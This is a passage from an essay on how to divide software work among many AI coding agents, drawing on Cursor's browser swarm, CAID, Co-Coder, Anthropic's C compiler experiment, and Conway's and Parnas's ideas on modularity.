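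That was a sensible way to finish the task, but it departed from the project's purpose. A planner might have caught it from the hand-off, but only if it had known that "from scratch" excluded temporary help. Cursor corrected the problem in a later run by stating its policy on libraries and naming the ones the agents must not use. People couldn't correct the problem during a run because the harness only let them stop the run.

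The later run also split the program into many self-contained crates, Rust's term for packages. Until then it had been one large unit, and hundreds of agents compiling it at once had overloaded the machine's disk. The restructuring badly broke the code, but the agents got it working again within a few days, and the system then produced several times as much as before. This is the best evidence in Cursor's account that a hierarchy can carry out a large design change. It is weaker evidence that planners can recognize when such a change is needed, because Lin doesn't record whether they or people chose the new structure.

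### What outsiders made of the browser

Cursor announced the project on 14 January 2026 with a screen recording and a link to the code. Two days later, the blogger embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code didn't compile. An attempt to build it had stopped with 34 errors, none of the latest 100 commits that the blogger tried had compiled cleanly, and there were no build instructions. The blogger also criticized the code for having no "intention behind it".

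The error rate that Cursor accepted explains some of this. At the peak commit rate, 100 commits took six minutes, and a few short-lived errors at a time would produce an unbroken run of failures. But Cursor had published the code without the clean snapshot that its own method called for, so readers could not tell temporary faults from a browser that had never worked.

Cursor soon added instructions. Willison (2026) followed them and got a working browser, as he reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post with the same title as Lin's. The browser displayed Google's home page and Willison's own site legibly, but with a garbled tab name, badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign beside one of them. Willison took the mistakes as a sign that the agents hadn't simply wrapped an existing browser engine. His test refutes the charge that the browser could not run, but it provides little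 evidence about the design of its code.

Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) addresses the design more directly. Werner Heijstek, a director at the firm, ran the public code through Sigrid, an analysis tool the firm sells. He estimated that human developers would need about 110 person-years to write the code. Its maintainability scored 1.3 out of 5 stars, among the worst 5% of the systems the firm sees. That score implies that a change would take about four times as long as in a four-star system. The architecture scored 2.1 out of 5 because the components were tightly coupled, which made a change to one more likely to have side effects in others.

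These scores are about as close as anyone has come to measuring the browser's conceptual integrity, but they cover only part of it, because a program can have separate, tidy modules that follow incompatible ideas. The firm also profits when companies worry about the quality of AI-written code, and it didn't specify whether it had measured the version before or after the division into crates. Heijstek acknowledged that such scores are understandable in an experiment. Still, one would expect tight coupling if each worker made its own change fit and no agent watched over the whole.

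The critic embedding-shapes also built a rival browser. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that one person and one Codex agent wrote it in three days, using 20,000 lines of Rust and no outside Rust libraries. FastRender had about 1.6 million lines by Willison's count. The small browser showed Willison's site with everything in the right place except for a missing image, and Willison found its code fairly readable.

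The small browser shows that a basic browser didn't need a hierarchy, and that one person who knew what the product was for could keep it small. The comparison is unequal, though, because the small browser is a basic renderer and Cursor's agents were attempting much more, including a JavaScript engine. The small browser's author also steered the agent throughout, which Cursor's harness didn't allow.

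Cursor's staff have since made only modest claims for the browser as a product. In Goldman's *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026), the Cursor engineer Jonas Nelle said he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today". By July, Lin was calling it a successful proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software". According to The Decoder, the redesigned swarm that rebuilt SQLite reached 1,000 commits a second, more than Git could handle. It also produced the much tidier set of packages described earlier. *Cursor Agent Swarms*, notes on that experiment, points out that Cursor was testing its own system on a single task, and that SQLite comes with an unusually large suite of tests. Most products have no comparable tests to guide planners.

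### A manager with two or four engineers

Unlike the browser project, a smaller experiment had a control group. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) built CAID, a system in which one manager directs a few "engineer" agents, and compared it with a single agent using the same model and software.

The manager begins by drawing a dependency graph, a map of which parts of the program need which others. A part becomes ready only when everything it depends on has been merged:

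Ready(*v*) ⇔ every part that *v* depends on is already in the main branch.

The manager then gives ready parts to available engineers, keeping closely connected files together. Its instructions are structured data that list the files, functions and dependencies involved. Each engineer works in its own copy of the repository, runs the relevant tests and submits a commit. If the merge fails, that engineer fetches the latest code and resolves the conflict. The manager updates the graph after each merge and assigns more work.

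In the price example, if the manager recorded that the bulk update depends on the cache, B could not start until the cache was in the main branch, so B's copy would contain it. If the manager missed the dependency, both tasks could run at once and the original fault would return. CAID therefore relies on the manager knowing in advance which decisions affect each other, and Yan doubts that a main agent can know this.

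Geng and Neubig used two benchmarks. In Commit0-Lite, agents complete Python libraries from a skeleton and a set of tests. In PaperBench, they reproduce the main work of a research paper in code, which another model then grades. The manager had four engineers on Commit0-Lite and two on PaperBench. The last two columns give CAID's cost and running time as multiples of the single agent's.

| Benchmark | Model | One agent | CAID | Cost | Time |
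|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 63.3% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| PaperBench | MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5% | 36.1% | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| PaperBench | GLM 4.7 | 38.0% | 45.4% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Commit0-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1% | 59.1% | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Commit0-Lite | MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3% | 57.0% | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Commit0-Lite | GLM 4.7 | 42.9% | 46.5% | 2.9 | 1.6 |

The paper's headline gains of 25.6 and 14.7 percentage points both came from MiniMax. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest single agent on both benchmarks, gained about six points on each. CAID was also slower in every case because merging and testing still happened in sequence, even though its engineers worked in parallel.

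These results look better for teams than those of Kim and colleagues, who gave teams and single agents the same total budget, whereas CAID spent more than the single agent. Geng and Neubig checked whether the single agent would catch up if they raised its limit from 100 steps to 200, and it improved little or got worse. But on PaperBench the single Claude agent had used only about 67 steps on average under the 100-step limit, so it mostly didn't need the extra steps. A stronger test would have been to spend the extra money on a separate reviewer, as Cognition does.

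Another CAID experiment shows how much of the gain came from having a manager. All the engineers shared one folder, and the manager told them to keep to separate files. This setup scored 56.1% on Commit0-Lite, about halfway between the single agent and full CAID, and 55.5% on PaperBench, slightly below the single agent. Commit0's skeleton already shows how the library fits together, whereas on PaperBench the manager has to work out a structure from the paper. Planning alone helped only on the benchmark where someone had already made the main design decisions.

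The manager could also choose the wrong work. In one run on the minitorch library, it never assigned anyone to `autodiff.py`, a file on which many tests depended, and the result passed 8.7% of the tests. In another run it did assign the file, and 34.3% passed. A single agent, which left the same file incomplete, reached 17.4%. Increasing the number of engineers from four to eight worsened the results on Commit0-Lite, partly because the smaller tasks caused more conflicts and partly because the manager had more to track. A tree of planners might reduce the manager's load, but CAID didn't try one.

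In CAID, Geng and Neubig also tested the kind of central check that Cursor removed. On eight of the libraries, they had the manager review every engineer's code before it was merged. The pass rate rose from 55.1% to 60.2%, and the running time rose by about 64%, which is a rough guide to the delay such a check causes. That delay is manageable for a manager with a few engineers, but with hundreds of workers, the queue for review would soon take longer than the work itself.

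### Hierarchies in current coding tools

Most programmers use a much flatter hierarchy than Cursor's. In Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a main agent talks to the user and can start subagents, each with a fresh context and a task the main agent wrote. OpenAI made subagents generally available in Codex in March 2026, with built-in types called explorer, worker and default, and Willison found them very similar to Claude Code's. Users can define their own types, each with its own instructions and model. In an example from the Codex documentation, one subagent reproduces a bug in a settings window, a second traces the responsible code, and a third makes the smallest fix once the cause is clear.

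Willison values subagents mainly because they save space in the main agent's context. The main agent holds the intent, but it can also plan, edit, delegate and decide when to stop. A similar mix of roles overwhelmed Cursor's continuous executor, though combining these roles probably matters much less with three subagents than with three hundred.

For longer jobs, Anthropic separated the roles into a planner, a generator that writes the code, and an evaluator. In an earlier version, one agent turned the specification into a list of tasks and another built the features one at a time. Neither arrangement is a swarm, and both fit Yan's advice to keep the writing in one place. Anthropic kept an evaluator, whereas Cursor dropped its judge but has since brought checking back in its own products. Cursor's *Introducing Long-running Agents* describes several agents that check each other's work against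 the plan, and reports that people accepted these agents' much larger pull requests about as often as other agents' pull requests.

Cursor has also gone back to a single agent at the top. *Introducing Projects* (Lindh, September 2026) announced Projects, a feature that gives each body of work one coordinator, which keeps the context for months and can delegate to thousands of subagents. A job that long will fill the coordinator's context window many times over, so reasons can again be lost in summaries.

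## The view that the division of work should follow the product's architecture

Dividing the work to match the product's architecture, with one module for each agent or small team, is attractive because a coordinator has less to remember when the parts depend less on each other. Each agent needs to know only the decisions inside its own module and how the neighbouring modules should behave. Whoever draws the module boundaries makes the most important design decisions, and after that nobody has to keep the whole design in one context window.

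### Conway's argument

The idea goes back to the programmer Melvin Conway, who asked in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) whether an organisation's structure predicts the structure of the systems it designs. He used "system" broadly enough to cover a weapon, a transport network or a set of laws.

Conway argued that a group makes design decisions before it starts designing. It can't begin work until someone has divided the job, which requires some idea of what the parts will be. A manager who assigns one team to the screens and another to the database has already decided that these are separate parts. Each further delegation rules out more designs, because two teams that don't talk to each other can't produce a design that requires them to. Conway concluded that no design group can be "both organized and unbiased".

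He then drew the finished system as a graph, with a node for each subsystem and a line between any two that communicate. The groups that designed two connected subsystems must have negotiated an interface, since parts rarely fit together by chance, while groups whose subsystems aren't connected had nothing to negotiate. Every connection in the product therefore corresponds to a connection between people. The product and the organisation have identical graphs if each subsystem had its own group. If one group designed several subsystems, their nodes become a single node in the organisation's graph.

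Conway put "proof" in quotation marks when he introduced this argument, and he admitted in a note that the claim may be trivial, depending on what counts as negotiation. He later recalled that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected the paper because he hadn't proved his thesis. The doubtful step is the claim that the designers must have negotiated. A programmer can read another team's code and call a function in it without speaking to anyone. That was a small exception in 1968, but coding agents normally work this way.

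Conway's best-known example is a research company that had eight people to write two compilers, programs that translate code into a form the computer can run. It put five people on the compiler for the language COBOL and three on the one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three. The story illustrates the claim, but it's only an anecdote, and COBOL may have needed more phases regardless of how many people worked on it.

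Conway also used the argument to explain why large systems fall apart during development. Projects take on too many people because the first designers see that the job is big, and because a manager who misses a deadline without having used everyone available looks negligent. With so many possible lines of communication, managers restrict who talks to whom so that people can get work done. The product then has gaps where people didn't talk to each other. For this reason, Conway denied that two people working for a year are equivalent to a hundred people working for a week. The two groups would design different systems, and he expected the pair's to be better.

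### Using the law in reverse

Conway advised organising a design effort according to its need for communication. Brooks cited Conway's paper in *The Mythical Man-Month* and called the idea Conway's law. Later writers reasoned that if the organisation shapes the product, managers who want a particular architecture can arrange their teams to match it. Wikipedia's *Conway's law* quotes James Coplien and Neil Harrison's 2004 rule to make sure that the organisation is compatible with the product's architecture. Kelly, in *Empirical research supports Conway's Law*, goes further and reasons that if the law holds, designing software starts with designing the organisation. Speakers on a podcast from the software consultancy Thoughtworks trace the recent enthusiasm for the law to microservices, an architecture in which a product is made up of many small programs that run separately.

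Suppose a shop wants to keep its price-handling code separate from its checkout page. It can give each to a different team and have the teams agree on a short list of functions that the checkout will use to get prices. A barrier to communication between the teams then helps keep the modules separate, because if the checkout team can't easily arrange an exception, such as direct access to the price team's tables, it will probably use the agreed functions.

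Conway himself saw a weakness in this method. How much two groups need to talk depends on the current design of the system, and the first design is almost never the best, so an organisation that fits it will resist the second. Conway wanted lean, flexible organisations for this reason, but he also noted that a manager's prestige depended on the size of the budget, which discouraged managers from keeping their organisations lean.

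Matching teams to modules also does not determine what the modules should be. A company could divide a product into modules for reading data, calculating and printing, give each module its own team, and its organisation would match the architecture perfectly.

### Parnas's two ways to build an index

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), David Parnas offered a way to choose how to divide a program into modules. He defined a module as a responsibility assigned to someone, so the paper is also about dividing work. He compared two ways to divide a small program that makes a keyword index.

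The program takes a list of lines, such as titles. It makes every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, then prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. For the line "keep designs coherent" the output is

- coherent keep designs
- designs coherent keep
- keep designs coherent

so that a reader can find the title under any of its words.

Parnas thought most programmers would divide the program into the steps of a flowchart. An input module reads the lines and stores them in memory, a second makes the shifts, a third sorts them, a fourth prints them, and a fifth runs the others in order. Each module passes tables to the next, so all the programmers have to know how the tables are laid out, including that each word of memory holds four characters.

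Parnas's alternative keeps that knowledge in one place. A line-storage module holds the text, and the other modules access it through functions. For example, `CHAR(r, w, c)` returns character *c* of word *w* in line *r*, however the module stores it. The circular shifter offers similar functions for the shifted lines, which work the same way for the caller whether the shifts are already in memory or computed on request. Each module contains a design decision that the rest of the program doesn't need to depend on, a principle Parnas called information hiding.

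He then listed five decisions that someone might well want to change later. The table shows which modules each change would affect.

| Decision that changes | Division by steps | Division by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each word of memory | Every module | Line storage |
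| Keeping an index of the shifts instead of the shifts themselves | Shifter, sorter and output | Shifter |
| Sorting the whole list before printing starts | Sorter and output | Sorter |

Both programs work, and Parnas noted that they might even be identical once assembled, but the two divisions differ in how people can work on them. In the division by steps, the groups have to design the tables together before any of them can get far. In the other division, they have to agree only on function names and input types, so they can start working separately much sooner. Parnas also made what he called a subjective judgment that a reader could understand the second version's modules one at a time, whereas the first version made sense only as a whole. His evidence was an example that a good programmer could finish in a week or two, along with some student projects.

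One of his specific recommendations fits the shop's stale lamp price exactly. A data structure and all the procedures that read or change it should belong to a single module. Agent B broke the cache because its bulk update wrote straight to the database. Under Parnas's rule, B would have had to go through the existing update function:

```python
def set_many_prices(new_prices):
    for item, amount in new_prices.items():
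        set_price(item, amount)
```

B's copy still has no cache, and B still knows nothing about A's work. But A's version of `set_price` clears the old entry, so after the merge the lamp costs 80. Neither agent had to send a message. The program is slower, though, because it now updates the items one at a time. Parnas expected such slowdowns too, and suggested tools that would insert the code of small functions directly where other modules call them.

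The rule only helps if the designer chooses the right decision to hide, and Parnas got this partly wrong in his own example. He specified the order in which the circular shifter lists its results, although no other module needed that order. This ruled out a version that produces the shifts in alphabetical order from the start. He noticed this only in hindsight and called it a design error.

### Five matched pairs of programs

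Conway's law predicts that a loose organisation will build a product from loosely connected parts. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures*, tested this by comparing successful open-source programs with programs that do the same job but were built by small teams who worked closely together. The open-source volunteers were scattered across many countries and employers, while most of the small teams worked in one company and at one site.

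They measured how far a change could spread. If file A calls a function in file C, and C calls one in E, then a change to E might require a change to C and then to A. The propagation cost is the average share of a program's files that a change to one file could affect, counting the file itself and every indirect path. In the paper's small example of six files, 15 of the 36 possible pairs are linked in this way, which gives

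15 / 36 ≈ 42%.

A low figure means the program is modular. The researchers split the operating-system pair into two comparisons because Solaris was much larger than any version of Linux.

| Product | Open-source project | Propagation cost | Close-knit team | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% |
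| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux 2.1.32 | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% |
| Operating system | Linux 2.6.8 | 7.2% | XNU | 24.8% |
| Database | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% |

In all five pairs, the open-source program was more modular, by a factor of 2.3 to 6.1. If the organisation made no difference, the chance of this happening would be (1/2)⁵, or about 3%.

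Gnumeric is the exception among the open-source programs, and MacCormack and colleagues looked into why. One person had made almost 40% of its changes, and four people had made about 70%. In the Apache web server, an open-source program with a propagation cost below 1%, the four busiest people made less than 25%. So Gnumeric was really the work of a close-knit team, and its design resembles what such a team would produce. This counts in the hypothesis's favour, although the researchers found the explanation only after seeing the result.

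The comparison has some weaknesses. Companies rarely let outsiders read their code, so some of the commercial programs are versions whose code the company later made public. The researchers matched the programs by type and size but didn't check that they had the same features. Open-source projects often start after a type of product has matured, so their designers can learn from earlier attempts.

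More important for anyone who wants to use the law in reverse, the results could have two causes. Scattered volunteers may produce modular code because they seldom talk. Or a project's founders may make it modular on purpose, because volunteers won't join if they have to understand the whole program first. Separating the teams will make the product more modular only if the first cause is at work. MacCormack and colleagues think both are, but they can't distinguish their effects with the data they have.

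### When organisations and products don't match

*The Mirroring Hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016), a wider review of 142 studies from software, cars, aircraft, construction and other industries, gives a more mixed picture. The hypothesis is a more precise form of Conway's law. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each have a task, and the only dependency is that Bob's task depends on Alice's. The hypothesis predicts some tie between Alice and Bob, such as regular conversation, a shared office or a common employer, and none between Carol and the others. It doesn't specify whether the tie or the dependency came first.

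Of the 142 studies, 68 examined whether ties and dependencies in fact matched.

| Result | Companies and industries | Open collaborative projects |
|---|---|---|
| They matched | 35 | 5 |
| They partly matched | 11 | 3 |
| They did not match | 4 | 10 |

Of the studies done inside and between companies, 70% fully support the hypothesis. In open collaborative projects, most of which produced software, it fails more often than it holds. This doesn't contradict the matched pairs, where open source was the main evidence for the hypothesis, because the two kinds of study examined different things. Four of the five supporting studies of open projects found that the code as a whole was modular, while most of the opposing ones found that particular groups of people didn't correspond to particular modules. Leading developers worked throughout the code, and short-lived groups worked together intensively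 on one part before moving on. In FreeBSD, programmers in different parts of the world changed the same module on the same day.

Colfer and Baldwin attribute this to digital tools. The participants could see each other's work as it changed, try out an edit quickly and undo it if it did damage. They often didn't need to talk, because they could learn what the others had done by reading the code.

The remaining 74 studies examined whether matching helps, and 64 of them concerned companies. Organisations whose division of work matched their product's architecture did well in 21 studies and badly in 6. Those without a match did well in 13 and badly in 10. Those with a partial match did well in all 20 studies of them. Management researchers like to study successful companies, as Colfer and Baldwin point out, so the last figure probably overstates the benefit of partial matching.

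In the ten cases where a mismatch did harm, the company had divided the work into modules before it understood how the parts affected each other. Ford quickly moved the design of car modules to its suppliers and failed, while Hyundai took longer over the same change and seemed to be succeeding. Chrysler outsourced the windscreen wipers for the Jeep Cherokee and gave the supplier a written specification of the interface. The supplier misunderstood part of the specification, and the two companies had to start again, with daily phone calls.

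Companies can also organise themselves too closely around their product's current design. Makers of photolithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, had done this, and they failed to see the advantages of a new arrangement of the same components. Colfer and Baldwin call this the mirroring trap. Their solution is a partial match, in which each group does only its own work but knows a good deal about its neighbours' work. A company that assembles a complex product from other firms' parts needs to know about more than the parts it makes itself.

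### Faults and delays

The studies so far give little information about the damage that a poor division of work does to software. In a 2008 case study, *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili looked for such damage in Windows Vista, which had more than 50 million lines of code and several thousand engineers. They used eight measures of the organisation behind each binary (a compiled file such as a program or library), including how many engineers had edited the binary, how many of those had since left the company, and what share of the edits came from the part of the organisation that owned it.

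Another measure was the lowest-ranking manager whose staff had made more than 75% of the edits to a binary. In the paper's example, 190 of a binary's 250 edits came from one manager's staff of seven, so the binary has a clear owner. If the edits had come from all over the company, its owner would have been a senior executive with little knowledge of the code.

These measures predicted which binaries would fail better than the usual code measures did. Of the binaries they marked as likely to fail, 86.2% failed, and they caught 84.0% of all those that failed. The corresponding figures were 78.6% and 79.9% for predictions from the amount of recently changed code, and 74.4% and 69.9% for predictions from the code's dependencies. However, the difficulty of some parts of Windows may explain why they had both more engineers and more failures. Nagappan and colleagues also didn't measure whether the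 teams matched the architecture, so their results support clear ownership more directly than they support Conway's law.

A 2006 study by Marcelo Cataldo and colleagues is closer to the point, because it compared the coordination that programmers needed with the coordination they actually had. One table records which programmer changed which files, and another records which files depend on each other. Multiplying them gives the pairs of programmers who need to coordinate:

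*C* = *A* *D* *A*ᵀ,

where *A* is the table of assignments, *D* is the table of dependencies and *A*ᵀ is *A* with its rows and columns exchanged. If 20 pairs need to coordinate and 15 of them do, the "congruence" is 15/20, or 75%. The researchers counted a pair as coordinating if the two were on the same team, worked at the same site, talked in online chat or commented on the same change request. As MacCormack and colleagues summarise the result, programmers finished tasks faster when communication matched the dependencies.

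As the work proceeds, though, different pairs of people need to coordinate, and an organisation chart goes out of date. Cataldo and Herbsleb, in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, criticise the theory of modules for treating coordination as static, as if a good division of work at the start were enough.

### What carries over to agents

Agents remove the main practical obstacle to using Conway's law in reverse, which is the difficulty of reorganising people. A harness can dissolve one team and start another by writing new instructions, and agents don't resist reorganisation to protect their staff. When Cursor split its browser into separate packages, the hard part was repairing the code. A company would also have had to reorganise hundreds of people. Agent teams could in principle follow the dependencies as they change. Conway wanted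 this flexibility, and Cataldo and Herbsleb found it missing from the theory.

The reason for matching teams to modules also applies to agents. Colfer and Baldwin explain mirroring as a way to save scarce mental effort, and an agent's context window is similarly scarce. If an agent can understand a module from its own code and its neighbours' interfaces, it has more of that window left for the task. Under Parnas's division by steps, the agent would have to read most of the program first.

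It is less clear that restricting communication between agents makes their code more modular. Cursor's workers exchanged no messages, which is about as loose as an organisation can be. Software Improvement Group found the parts of their browser tightly coupled, though by Conway's reasoning there should have been few connections between them. The doubtful step in Conway's argument probably explains this. A worker that wants something from another part of the program can read the code and call whatever it finds there, without messaging another worker. This is only one program, and it isn't known how modular the code would have been if agents running the same model had communicated.

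Sharing a model only partly makup for a lack of communication between agents. Copies of a model have the same general habits and may often make the same choice without consulting each other, but they can't count on it, as shown by the two agents that stored students as a list and as a dictionary. They also share no history. When a worker stops after its task, its successor has the code but may not have the reasons for it, much as when the engineers left Microsoft.

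Giving each agent its own files isn't enough either, even though it prevents most textual conflicts. Agent B could put its bulk update in a new file of its own and still write directly to the database. The decision about how prices are stored stays hidden only if the programming language, the database's permissions or an automatic check prevents other modules from bypassing `set_price`.

The partial match suggests a sensible compromise in which agents can read other modules' code but edit only their own. The agent responsible for the checkout could read the price module's code to learn why an interface behaves as it does, but it would ask that module's agent to make any change. This reading uses some of the agent's context and may lead it to rely on the module's internals. But it also gives an agent outside the module a chance to notice that the boundary is in the wrong place.

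A researcher could test Conway's law on agents directly by giving the same specification to several teams that differ only in which members can communicate, then comparing the products' propagation costs. This would be far easier than studying companies, since the researcher could repeat the test many times with the same model. It could also separate the two causes that MacCormack and colleagues couldn't, because the researcher would assign at random which members can communicate.

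### Dividing the work by algorithm

In *When Parallelism Pays Off*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026) instead took the architecture as given and asked how best to divide it among agents. Their system, Co-Coder, builds small Python projects from written requirements and diagrams.

Splitting the files between more agents lets more work happen at once, but each dependency that crosses from one agent to another costs time and money, because the second agent has to be told about the first agent's work. For a division of the files *P*, Yang and colleagues want the lowest value of

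*T*(*P*) = *W*(*P*) + *α* *C*(*P*).

*W* is the time taken by the longest chain of work that must happen in order, *C* is the total strength of the dependencies that cross between agents, and *α* sets how much *C* matters. Suppose the shop needs four files. The price module takes 4 minutes to write. A bulk update and a price screen take 3 minutes each, and each depends on the price module with a strength of 2. A help page takes 5 minutes and depends on nothing. With *α* = 1, the choices include the following.

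| Division of the files | *W* | *C* | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent writes everything | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| One agent per file | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Prices, bulk update and screen together; help page apart | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Prices and bulk update together; screen apart; help page apart | 7 | 2 | 9 |

The last division is the best. The bulk update can't start until the price module is ready, so a second agent would save no time on it. Writing the screen at the same time as the bulk update saves 3 minutes, and the crossing adds only 2.

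Real projects have too many possible divisions to try them all, so Co-Coder uses a series of shortcuts.

1. A language model turns the requirements into a blueprint, which lists every file, the classes and functions it defines, and the other files it imports. The model then criticises and corrects the blueprint.
2. Co-Coder makes a graph of the files. It estimates the work in each file from the size of its interface, and the strength of each dependency from the names that the two files share. A name that one file defines and the other uses counts for more than a name that both take from elsewhere.
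3. It sets aside the hubs. A file that many others use, such as a list of shared constants, gets an agent to itself, so that nobody has to wait for an agent that is busy with something else. Top-level files that use many others go to a single agent, which joins the parts together.
4. An existing algorithm called Infomap groups the remaining files. It imagines someone wandering through the graph at random and following strong dependencies more often than weak ones. Files among which the wanderer tends to stay form a group, and each group goes to one agent.
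5. Co-Coder takes some files back out of their groups if they could be written in parallel, as with the price screen.
6. Each agent starts on a file as soon as the files it depends on are finished. At the end, a leader runs the tests and sends each failure to the agent responsible for the file.

CAID's manager drew a dependency graph and used its judgement to keep closely connected files together. Co-Coder calculates the grouping instead, so the result does not depend on how full the manager's context is.

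### What Co-Coder gained

Yang and colleagues tested Co-Coder on 28 projects from two benchmarks. The 10 from DevEval have about three files each, while the 18 from CodeProjectEval average 12 files and 2,371 lines. They compared Co-Coder with a single agent, a team with one agent per file, and Claude Code's Agent Teams, in which a lead agent decides how to divide the work and the members message each other. All the systems received the same blueprint and used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The figures are averages over three runs of each project.

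| Benchmark | Method | Tests passed | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevEval | One agent | 56.8% | 800 s | $0.25 |
| DevEval | One agent per file | 57.7% | 806 s | $0.36 |
| DevEval | Agent Teams | 54.1% | 536 s | $0.23 |
| DevEval | Co-Coder | 68.1% | 442 s | $0.18 |
| CodeProjectEval | One agent | 20.1% | 2,756 s | $1.03 |
| CodeProjectEval | One agent per file | 23.3% | 1,771 s | $1.65 |
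| CodeProjectEval | Agent Teams | 16.3% | 680 s | $0.38 |
| CodeProjectEval | Co-Coder | 34.1% | 1,315 s | $0.67 |

Co-Coder passed 11 to 14 percentage points more of the tests than the single agent, took about half the time and cost roughly a third less. Giving each agent one file was a careless way to divide the work. Those agents kept producing interfaces that didn't fit together and then had to rewrite them, which made this method the most expensive on both benchmarks and barely better than the single agent.

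Co-Coder's advantage over the single agent tended to be larger in projects with more dependencies per file, with a correlation of 0.65 across the 16 larger projects in which at least some tests passed. On simpy, for instance, Co-Coder passed 58 of 149 tests on average and the single agent passed 10. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that teams did worst when each step depended on the one before, because Co-Coder gives such steps to one agent or makes the second agent wait. Where there are many dependencies, it works more like Yan's single writer than like a team.

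The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the grouping, because the agents with one file each also lacked Co-Coder's rule about waiting for finished files. That rule could have helped however the files were grouped, since an agent that can read a finished file's real interface doesn't have to guess at it. A useful comparison would have kept the waiting rule and grouped the files at random.

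The result for Agent Teams calls for even more caution. Claude Code was running on another company's small model, and some of its runs appear to have ended before the agents had built much. On one project, it ran for about two minutes, spent two cents and passed none of 191 tests. The result is therefore weak evidence of how Agent Teams performs with the models it was made for. No method passed any tests on Flask, the largest project, at 9,314 lines. It is still unclear whether the advantage would hold with a much stronger single agent or a much larger product.

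Yang and colleagues measured tests, time and cost, and didn't compare the architecture of the finished programs. Their results therefore support fitting the agents to the design, but don't show whether the arrangement of agents changes the design, which is what Conway claimed.

### What a dependency graph leaves out

Co-Coder can only work with the dependencies in its blueprint, which it finds from imports between files. In the original version of the price example, the cache and the bulk update both use the database but not each other, so the graph might have no line between their files. Both files could still go to the same agent because they are close to the database, but the graph doesn't show that every price change has to clear the cache. Such invariants resemble the hidden connections that spoiled Ford's modules. If all price changes had to go through `set_price`, the dependency would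 appear in the graph and the invariant would stay inside one module.

How well the work can be divided therefore depends on the architecture. When almost every file depends on almost every other, Co-Coder puts them all in one group and a single agent does the work in order. Parnas's division by steps partly has this problem, because all five modules share the layout of the tables. An algorithm can detect that such a program is hard to divide, but a designer has to recognize that a line-storage module would make it easy.

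Strict ownership also makes the boundaries hard to correct. Co-Coder can send a failed test to the agent that owns the file, but a mistake in the blueprint may affect several agents without being any one agent's responsibility. Each could adjust its own file until the tests pass and leave the bad interface in place. When Parnas found that the definition of his circular shifter specified too much, he could change it because he was responsible for the whole program.

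## The view that written specifications and tests should carry the design

The fourth answer is to put the design intent in the repository, as specifications that every agent can read and tests that a machine can run. The agent that built a module has often stopped running by the time somebody questions the module's boundary, and its successor starts with an empty context window and whatever the repository contains.

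Agents and planners lose parts of the design intent in summaries and hand-offs, whereas a file stays the same until somebody edits it. An agent also doesn't have to read, remember or agree with a test, because the test fails whenever a change breaks the rule it checks. As the number of agents grows, checking increases more slowly than discussion, because each agent only has to run one shared set of tests on its merged code.

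### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Anthropic tested this idea in February 2026. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher there, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, cost just under $20,000 and produced a 100,000-line program.

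Carlini's specification was short. The compiler had to use only Rust's standard library, be compatible with the established open-source compiler GCC, compile Linux, and support several kinds of processor. He specified a few points of the internal design, such as an intermediate form of the code that allows several rounds of optimisation, and left the rest to the agents.

There was no planner, and the agents claimed tasks themselves. Each ran in a loop with the same instructions to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work and decide what to do next.

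1. An agent wrote a small text file named after its task, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, into a shared folder called `current_tasks`.
2. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git rejected the second claim and that agent chose something else.
3. The agent did the work on its own copy of the repository, merged in the other agents' changes, sent back the result and deleted its text file.
4. The harness started a new session in a fresh container, with no memory of the last one.

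Cursor's twenty equal agents had queued for a single lock on one file. Each of Carlini's agents locked only its own task, so a slow agent didn't hold up the others.

Nearly 2,000 sessions ran in 16 slots, an average of about 125 per slot. No session lasted long enough to keep track of the design throughout, and the agents could not message each other. They kept README files and progress notes for later agents, and an agent stuck on a bug would often leave a list of failed approaches.

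### How the tests directed the work

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built well-known open-source programs, and added tests to catch mistakes he saw the agents make. He thinks the tests have to be nearly perfect, because otherwise agents will solve the wrong problem.

He also designed the tests around the agents' weaknesses. A test run printed only a few lines and saved the details to a file, so that it didn't fill the context window. Since the agents couldn't tell the time and would spend hours testing, a fast option ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could detect when it had broken something, and the samples differed between agents so that together they covered everything.

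The tests were also a way to divide the work. While hundreds were failing, each agent could pick a different one, which gave it a small task with a clear end. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get it to compile a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis.

This stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, because compiling it is a single large test. All sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes, so they were no more useful than one agent.

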